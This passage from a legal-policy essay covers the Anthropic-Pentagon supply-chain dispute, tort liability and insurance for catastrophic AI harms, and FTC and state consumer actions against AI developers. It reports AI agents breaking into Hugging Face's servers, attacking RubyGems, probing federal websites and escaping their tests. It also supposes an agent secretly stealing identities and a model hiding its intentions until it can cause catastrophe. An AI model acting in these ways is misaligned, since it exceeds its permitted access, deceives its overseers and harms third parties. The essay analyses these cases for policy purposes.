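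The Pentagon objected mainly to giving a private supplier any say over lawful operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On that account, Anthropic's bans on those two uses would have restricted the military little. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A commander could reasonably worry that a supplier might raise doubts during a mission.

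Amodei replied that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael cited, and he offered to help the military move to another supplier.

The weapons ban is easier to defend than the surveillance ban. A manufacturer often knows best what its product cannot do safely, and aircraft makers routinely publish such limits. Anthropic also worried that Claude would collect more information about Americans than its users intended, but its case for the surveillance ban depended more on what the law should forbid. The Pentagon had a fair point that Congress should decide that, but Congress had not updated the law, so Anthropic wanted the limit in its contract.

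Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

### Two statutes, two courts

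Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, using two laws Congress passed to keep tampered technology out of government systems. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that the two laws provide different routes to court, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| | 2010 law on defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
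| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. GSA restored Anthropic's products to its purchasing systems on 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In August Lin issued a final ruling on nearly all of Anthropic's claims, and Anthropic won most of them.

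Lin held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government in public. To prove retaliation, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and lost the government's business only after it refused a contract term.

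Lin was not persuaded by the Pentagon's case. Anthropic's terms had contained the bans for two years, during which the Pentagon had cleared the company for classified work and praised its product. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after newspapers had reported the dispute. The designation rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which Lin found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

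She also held that officials should have let Anthropic respond before they acted, since it could have corrected a technical mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation, but Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

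Lin read the 2010 law as a defence against hidden sabotage, which does not describe a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, his order would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the Pentagon and also host Claude. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

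### The appeals ruling

Lin's ruling left the second designation in force. In April the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend it, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 25 September Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In the majority's view, a supplier can manipulate a product without meaning any harm, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot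 Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). Anthropic decides in training how each version of Claude will behave. The military could not escape that influence by keeping an old version, because it needs up-to-date models.

The majority also rejected the free speech claim, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott. A dispute over one contract term explains the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own supply chain much better than it explains those broader measures. The courts did disagree about how far Michael's complaints about the press had driven the Pentagon's decision.

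Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", showed that Congress meant deliberate deception, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority makes a good point that Congress wrote "adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, so the later law probably does not require an enemy. That still leaves open whether the person must act deceitfully, and Henderson's reading seems to me more natural on that question.

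The majority's reading covers every leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and so manipulate their products in this sense. Training a model never to help with biological weapons also counts. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, a description that fits all frontier models. The Pentagon would still have to find a risk to national security before excluding anyone, but courts give it wide latitude on that question. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what might get them excluded.

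On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, and the designation remains in force in the meantime.

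### How far a customer's power goes

In this dispute the government used its buying power to remove a developer's safety limits. A later administration could use the same power to demand stricter limits, and neither action would need a vote in Congress. Policy can also shift under one president. In August 2025 GSA agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government, and six months later Trump banned it. By April 2026 White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Such quick reversals make it hard for a developer to plan its safety practices around government purchasing.

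The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was then running at about $14 billion. Sales through other contractors and agencies brought in more. Yet Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of bans could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, because companies that sell to the government would drop Claude too. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave that little weight because she had blocked the bans by then.

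The government's influence therefore came mostly from what private companies feared it might do to them. Officials could use that influence to require safety tests, but the tests would bind only developers that wanted federal business or had customers who did. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and kept selling Claude to everyone else. A careless developer could also reject a safety condition, and purchasing law would not stop it from releasing its next model.

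## Liability: lawsuits and insurance

Liability applies to every developer, even one that seeks nothing from the government, and applying it to AI required no new law. Since 2024, families have been suing chatbot companies under the same negligence and defective-product rules that apply to cars and ladders. Each case concerns one person's death or breakdown, but judges must consider questions that would also arise after a much larger disaster, such as whether a model is a product and whether its developer must pay for what a user does with it.

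### The chatbot cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself that February after months of conversations with a chatbot on an app made by Character Technologies. She argued that the app was a defective product because the company had designed it to seem human and to hold teenagers' attention without adequate safeguards or warnings. The company replied that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbot's words.

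In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Tech Justice Law, a group that helped bring the case, describes this as a ruling that the outputs are not protected speech, which goes further than Conway did. Character Technologies had not invoked Section 230, so she did not rule on it.

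Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia had alleged that Google gave the app's makers significant help while knowing the dangers. A start-up's victims are more likely to be paid if a company of Google's size is also liable. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which does not bind other judges.

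The larger group of cases is against OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn families of the danger. OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' case with eleven others in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and paused all arguments over whether the claims were legally sound. OpenAI had supported the grouping, which the Raines opposed.

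The lawyers who asked for the grouping blame features of ChatGPT, including its memory of intimate details, its human-like mannerisms, and its tendency to flatter users and keep them talking. Lawyers in the social media cases got around Section 230 by suing over features. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases. None had reached a verdict by the start of December 2026, and the San Francisco court had not decided whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its output is speech, or whether Section 230 applies.

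The families could still win if they lose on the first of those questions. In the litigation that led to the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube, a California state court ruled that social media platforms are not "products" but let the negligence claims continue. Defendants can also use older arguments. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a New York online gambling case in which a federal judge dismissed claims about addictive design because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury.

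Two other sets of lawsuits concern ChatGPT users who hurt other people, and these bear more directly on catastrophic risk. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI failed to stop a separate federal suit on behalf of Soelberg's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A woman has also sued over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

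In ordinary negligence law, people seldom have a duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but courts make exceptions when the crime was foreseeable and the defendant's own conduct made it more likely. Someone who used a model to attack a power grid would also be a criminal acting on his own. If judges accept OpenAI's argument broadly, the victims of such an attack might have no one to sue who could pay their damages.

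### Losses too large to collect

Even if those victims win on every legal point, they may not be able to collect all the damages. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion, so under Learned Hand's test the developer should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But a developer worth $100 billion can pay at most 10 per cent of the loss and is judgment-proof for the rest, so its expected payment is only $100 million. Spending $300 million to remove the risk would therefore lose money for its shareholders, even though the public would benefit by far more than that.

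Losses in the trillions of dollars are plausible. One estimate, cited by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and an engineered virus could do more damage. Google's parent company is worth trillions and could, on paper, pay for a $1 trillion loss. But a technology company's value rests mostly on expected future profits, and a company that had just caused such a disaster would probably be worth much less by the time its victims sought compensation.

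*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts normally add punitive damages to a victim's compensation to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would also use them when an accident that a company can pay for reveals the risk of a larger one that it couldn't.

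In the example above, the developer escapes $900 million of expected harm. Suppose the same weakness in the model could also cause a smaller accident, such as a $10 million shutdown of one hospital's computers. To make up the difference, a court would set

punitive damages = escaped expected harm ÷ chance of the smaller accident

| Chance of the smaller accident | Punitive damages needed | Could a $100 billion company pay? |
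|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $9 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 50 | $45 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $90 billion | Barely |
| 1 in 1,000 | $900 billion | No |

With these numbers the method works only if the smaller accident is at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his method would not work for risks that are unlikely to produce a warning shot, meaning a smaller accident of the same kind. Hacking tools probably would produce one, since people misuse them often and on a small scale, but a model that hid its intentions until it could do great damage might give no warning.

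He also worries that companies would learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his paper, and in the discussion under it, he therefore limits the extra damages to cases where the best precautions against the small accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. A court would need technical experts to help it decide whether a case qualifies.

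The law is a bigger obstacle. Victims currently have to prove malice or recklessness to win punitive damages, and Weil thinks a legislature is more likely than a court to change that. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards will be constitutional if the punitive part is ten or more times the compensation. A $9 billion punitive award for $10 million of damage would be 900 times the compensation. A statute that set out the calculation in advance might help, because the Court is partly concerned that defendants get no fair notice of such awards, but asking it to uphold awards on that basis would be novel.

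### The case for putting liability first

Weil went further in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), calling liability "indispensable" and the "backbone" of any effective AI policy. He was answering Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas who had supported a ten-year federal ban on many state AI rules. Weil argued that regulators cannot write safety standards or approve models until people roughly agree on how dangerous AI is, and they do not. Liability does not require that agreement, he wrote, because damages grow with the harm, so a developer whose model is safe pays nothing, whatever its critics believe. Liability also protects people who are not the developer's customers and so cannot punish carelessness by switching to a rival.

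Weil's argument requires a change in the law, because negligence cases examine too few of a developer's decisions. When the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the driver should have bought a smaller car or stayed at home. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether a developer used the usual safety techniques, but not whether anyone should have built the model. A developer who follows all the usual techniques can therefore owe no damages for a disaster, even if those techniques are inadequate.

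Weil would apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply it to unusual activities that remain very dangerous even when everyone takes care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. A judge or a legislature could add frontier AI to that list. Weil also helped design a Rhode Island bill for a narrower set of cases. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it secretly steals identities by email. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if a human who did the same thing would have to, and if neither the user nor a company that had modified the model could have foreseen the theft.

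Weil is right that compensation does not depend on agreement about the risk. But punitive damages, the part of his plan that deals with catastrophes, require a jury to estimate that risk, which he says regulators cannot do. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 would award a hundred times as much as one that put it at 1 in 100,000, and experts disagree by at least that much. The jury would also be deciding just after an accident, when people tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

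### Proof, delay and secrecy

Causation will often be hard to prove. The families suing OpenAI have full chat logs, but they still have to show that ChatGPT's replies, rather than something else in a troubled life, led to the death. An attack that used several models, or an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer, might leave no logs with any company. Weil himself says liability can't address some harms, such as election interference, because the chain of causes is too long. He also accepts that developers might move abroad and that governments can exempt themselves from lawsuits.

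Lawsuits are also slow. The Raines are suing over GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, before any jury had heard a claim about it. The threat of damages can still influence a company long before a verdict, and chatbot companies added parental controls after the first suits. That threat has the least influence on a developer that expects to be either rich or bankrupt before anyone can collect damages.

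Scholars disagree about whether lawsuits expose dangers or help to hide them. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, argues that litigation is most useful when nobody yet knows what to regulate. Injured people sue, the court makes the company hand over documents, and regulators learn from those documents. Her example is fracking, which cracks rock to release oil and gas. It spread before anyone understood its effects on groundwater, and she thinks rules written at the start might have locked in mistakes.

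Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, is more sympathetic to negligence law than Weil is, because negligence law is broad enough to cover poorly protected model weights and models that a company uses only internally. But he thinks liability is in some ways "actively perverse", because a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which gives its lawyers a reason to discourage the investigation. Since most knowledge of frontier models' risks comes from the developers' own tests, he concludes that the government or independent experts urgently need the power to investigate before harm occurs.

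Sharkey's account fits small, frequent accidents, while Ramakrishnan's better fits rare disasters. If the first accident is enormous, the documents come out too late to prevent it, and until then the developer has a strong incentive not to write them.

### What insurers do

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless companies more, inspect them, make them pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to cover them. But insurance can also make companies less careful by shifting their risk to someone else, a problem called moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, but it did not fund the study.

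Trout concludes that insurers can do the most good where market pressure is weakest, in large accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers. A company whose product injures its own customers loses sales, so it already has a reason to fix the product. But frontier developers are racing for market share, often have overconfident founders, and gain only part of the benefit of their safety research because rivals can copy it. Trout would require the few leading developers to buy catastrophe-only cover from one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual that they own together. He would ban cover from an insurer wholly owned by the developer it insures, since the developer would still bear its own losses. He does not expect such a market to form without a mandate.

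A realistic amount of insurance would not cover the shortfall. If the $100 billion developer bought $20 billion of cover, its victims could collect $120 billion of their $1 trillion. The insurer's expected payment would be $20 million, so it would have little reason to spend much more than that on preventing the disaster. That could pay for a good team of inspectors, which is probably the most useful thing an insurance mandate would provide.

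The insurance market has instead been moving toward excluding AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American business policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Under the broadest of them, a general liability policy no longer covers injuries, property damage or defamation arising from generative AI. For some other types of policy, W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a wider exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. Insurers prefer to cover accidents that happen independently, as house fires mostly do, but a flaw in one popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

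These exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. Press reports in 2025 put OpenAI's cover for AI risks at up to $300 million, though one person familiar with the policy thought the real figure was lower. A $300 million policy would cover 0.03 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. Some insurers sell specialised AI policies, but an insurer that excludes AI risks no longer has a reason to check how a customer uses AI. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance is unlikely to work without liability, because a company has little reason to insure against damages it will never have to pay.

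### The nuclear model

American insurers faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Private companies would not build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per reactor. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress made reactor owners buy that cover, provided up to $500 million more in government money, and capped total liability at the sum of the two.

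Reactor owners have since replaced the government's cover with their own. Each reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's roughly 95 reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Together, the insurance and contributions make about $16 billion available. Above that total the industry owes nothing, and the Act requires only that Congress consider what else to do. In return for this limit, owners give up the right to argue, after a serious release of radiation, that they were not at fault. In 2024 Congress extended the Act until 2065.

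The worst American nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, so no accident has tested the plan for reactor operators to share larger costs. The Japanese government estimates that the 2011 Fukushima disaster will cost well over $100 billion, many times the American liability cap. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans et al., 2025) points out that the cap gets victims paid quickly but does nothing to reduce the possible damage.

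Shared liability is the most useful feature for AI, because it gives every company a reason to care how its rivals behave. Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal on Oxford Law Blogs would make frontier developers jointly liable for whatever one of them could not pay. If five developers were each worth $100 billion, victims could collect up to $500 billion of a $1 trillion loss. If that loss had a 0.1% chance of happening, the expected payment would rise from $100 million to $500 million. Half the harm would still be uncompensated, and a careful developer could reasonably object to paying for a reckless one.

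Congress would do harm if it copied only the Price-Anderson liability cap. A $16 billion limit would cut the developer's expected payment in the example from $100 million to $16 million. Reactor owners stay careful under such a low limit partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects them and can take away their licences, which it also uses to enforce the insurance requirement. Price-Anderson is part of a dedicated regulatory system, and frontier developers hold no comparable licence.

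*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the government insure AI developers directly and charge each one a fee based on its risk. Experts, some of them employed by the developers, would estimate that risk. To encourage honesty, a scoring method would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the experts as a group had predicted. Developers with billions at stake would have a strong reason to try to manipulate the scoring.

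### Proposals to extend or limit liability

Some members of Congress want to put developers under an explicit duty of care, while others want to limit their liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from many suits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their models at work, provided the developers publish information about how the models work and where they fail.

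*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a wider bargain. A developer could choose to meet the standards of a government-authorised private certifier, and in exchange it would be protected from liability when customers misused its model. This is closer to the copyright rule for websites than to Section 230, because the developer would have to earn its protection. But misuse by customers is one of the main ways a frontier model could cause a catastrophe. Victims would lose their best claim, so they would depend entirely on how strict the certifier was.

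In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) opposes making liability rules either stricter or more lenient for AI. Lyons argues that a job applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether a manager or an algorithm made the choice, so the same law should apply. This is persuasive for discrimination, which existing law already covers, but less so for a $1 trillion accident, because existing law offers no remedy when the defendant cannot pay. The R Street Institute, in *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, objects to leaving AI policy mainly to the courts, which it considers too unreliable.

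Strict liability also has critics who share Weil's aims. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that it could sharply raise what people pay to insure against injury. If that extra cost exceeded the value of the added safety, strict liability would leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. The argument is strongest for everyday accidents, which people's own insurance already covers fairly cheaply. It is weaker for a collapse of the power grid, because few people have a policy that would help them after one.

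The European Union never adopted the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 (Tran 2026, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*). Instead, it revised its general law on defective products, which now explicitly covers software, including AI. The new rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively hard to prove. De Boiscuille, in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, thinks many victims will still struggle to prove their cases. The revised law is closer to strict liability than most American negligence law is, but under either system, victims of a catastrophe could not recover full damages from a developer unable to pay them.

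## Consumer protection and competition law

Consumer protection officials can sue over a misleading claim or an unfair practice before the worst harm happens, without waiting for an injured person to prove damages. They can also ask a judge to make the company change how it works. Such an order binds even a developer that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Until 2026, though, the FTC used this power on AI mostly against small companies that exaggerated what their software could do.

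### The FTC's AI cases

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. Three were against sellers who had promised customers easy money from online shops run with AI. In another, the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service was as good as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000. Similar cases have followed. In August 2026 Cox Media Group and two other firms settled for a total of $930,000 after falsely claiming to offer an AI service, "Active Listening", that targeted adverts using conversations picked up by people's devices (FTC, 2026).

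The fifth case, against Rytr, went further. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could turn a few words into a detailed customer review, and the FTC accused it of giving its customers the means to mislead other people, rather than of misleading the customers themselves. The order that settled the case banned Rytr from selling any review-writing service. Andrew Ferguson, one of two commissioners who dissented, objected to condemning a tool merely because someone might use it for fraud. President Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025, and that December the FTC cancelled the order, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The reversal is defensible for a writing tool with honest uses, but frontier models have honest uses too, so the same reasoning would make it harder for the FTC to act against a developer whose customers use its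 model to attack others.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, and how they limit harm to children. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies it has not accused of anything.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that could discourage some safety measures. The FTC reasons that companies market their models as helpful, so customers expect the most accurate answers possible, and a developer that quietly steers its model towards some other goal probably deceives them. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC was warning companies that alter their models' answers to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*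 (Fentonmiller, 2026) objects that the FTC did not identify a single deceived customer and ignored Supreme Court rulings that protect what software expresses. The FTC's theory concerns undisclosed changes, so a developer could presumably still train a model to refuse questions about biological weapons if it told customers. A developer that keeps some safeguards secret to make them harder to evade would be more exposed to a deception claim.

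By then the FTC was turning to the frontier developers themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while running a security test. Other incidents followed. In September, Ferguson warned that humans would be held responsible for "rogue" AI, according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026). Two days later, an FTC official confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The investigation had begun that summer, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026).

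On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The marketing materials matter because a deception case needs a company statement to compare with what happened. On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC has therefore gained some influence over frontier developers without yet accusing either company of breaking the law.

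### Florida against OpenAI

State attorneys general can enforce their own consumer laws without the FTC's agreement. In April 2024 the attorney general of Massachusetts advised companies that the state's existing consumer law covered AI. That September, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The company had advertised a rate of severe errors below 1 in 100,000, which Texas considered probably inaccurate.

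On 1 June 2026, Florida filed a much larger case in a state court in Highlands County against OpenAI and, personally, its chief executive, Sam Altman. Its ten counts include negligence and violations of the state's law against deceptive and unfair practices, and the suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

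In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state supports its deception claim by comparing OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's record. It quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", its assurances to parents, and adverts that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm. The state argues that the adverts did not warn customers that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and cites a study in which about 45 per cent of chatbots' answers about world events contained errors. It also alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves.

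Florida extended the case in September. It asked the judge for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep children in Florida off ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the state's evidence, which includes OpenAI's agents getting into Hugging Face, attacking RubyGems (a code-sharing service) and trying to hack federal websites. Altman had just publicly agreed with a proposal to slow AI development, so the state's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

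On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI under their consumer laws, each in its own courts. Arkansas wants a judge to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work (Stan (2026), *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). The state would also prohibit self-improving models unless OpenAI first showed that their behaviour would match human values. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

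If a judge granted these requests, consumer law would work much like a licence to develop frontier models. A judge is unlikely to do so, because the usual remedy for a false claim is an order to stop making it. OpenAI could stop advertising ChatGPT as safe and keep training new models. A judge would also have to define adequate guardrails, and an appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because it required the laboratory to be reasonable without specifying how. Florida could more easily control what OpenAI sells in the state than what it trains elsewhere. OpenAI also has a point about the rest of the industry, since an order against it would leave its rivals free to continue.

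### Breaking a published safety framework

A more specific promise might support a stronger case. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from their models, and some states now require one. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has added certain safeguards. If it releases such a model without them, it has arguably deceived the public, as GeoCities did when it passed on details it had promised to keep private.

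A lawyer would have to show that the safety claim was material to customers. Someone who pays for help with emails probably did not choose a chatbot for its policy on biological weapons. But the FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it has enforced privacy policies that almost no customers had read. Banks and hospitals that buy AI models also have good reason to care about the seller's safety practices.

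The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem, because developers write it, interpret it and can change it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The group relied on California's frontier law, which makes breaking a published framework a violation in itself, so nobody has to prove that a customer was misled.

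The suits by Florida and Arkansas come closest to testing the argument under consumer law. Arkansas cites OpenAI's agents breaking out of their tests as well as the company's assurances about ChatGPT. But courts often dismiss broad slogans about safety as puffery, meaning sales talk too vague to rely on. A specific promise in a framework would be harder to dismiss.

Lawyers could also argue that careless development is unfair, whatever the company promised. In its 2024 paper *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, proposed using the FTC's data security cases, such as the one against Wyndham, as a model. The FTC could bring similar cases against developers that ignored the best safety practices, and settle them on terms that required outside audits or even the deletion of a model. LawAI thought this might produce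 something like licensing, one company at a time, if the courts allowed it. But it considered this only a stop-gap, and noted that other commentators had called Section 5 an awkward tool for risks such as weapons development.

LawAI also saw little sign in 2024 that the FTC wanted to take on AI safety more broadly. The subpoenas of October 2026 have changed that, but one of the legal theories LawAI suggested has become weaker. LawAI had argued that the FTC could pursue a developer whose model criminals foreseeably misuse, on the grounds that the developer supplied the means of deception. The FTC used that theory against Rytr and then abandoned the case.

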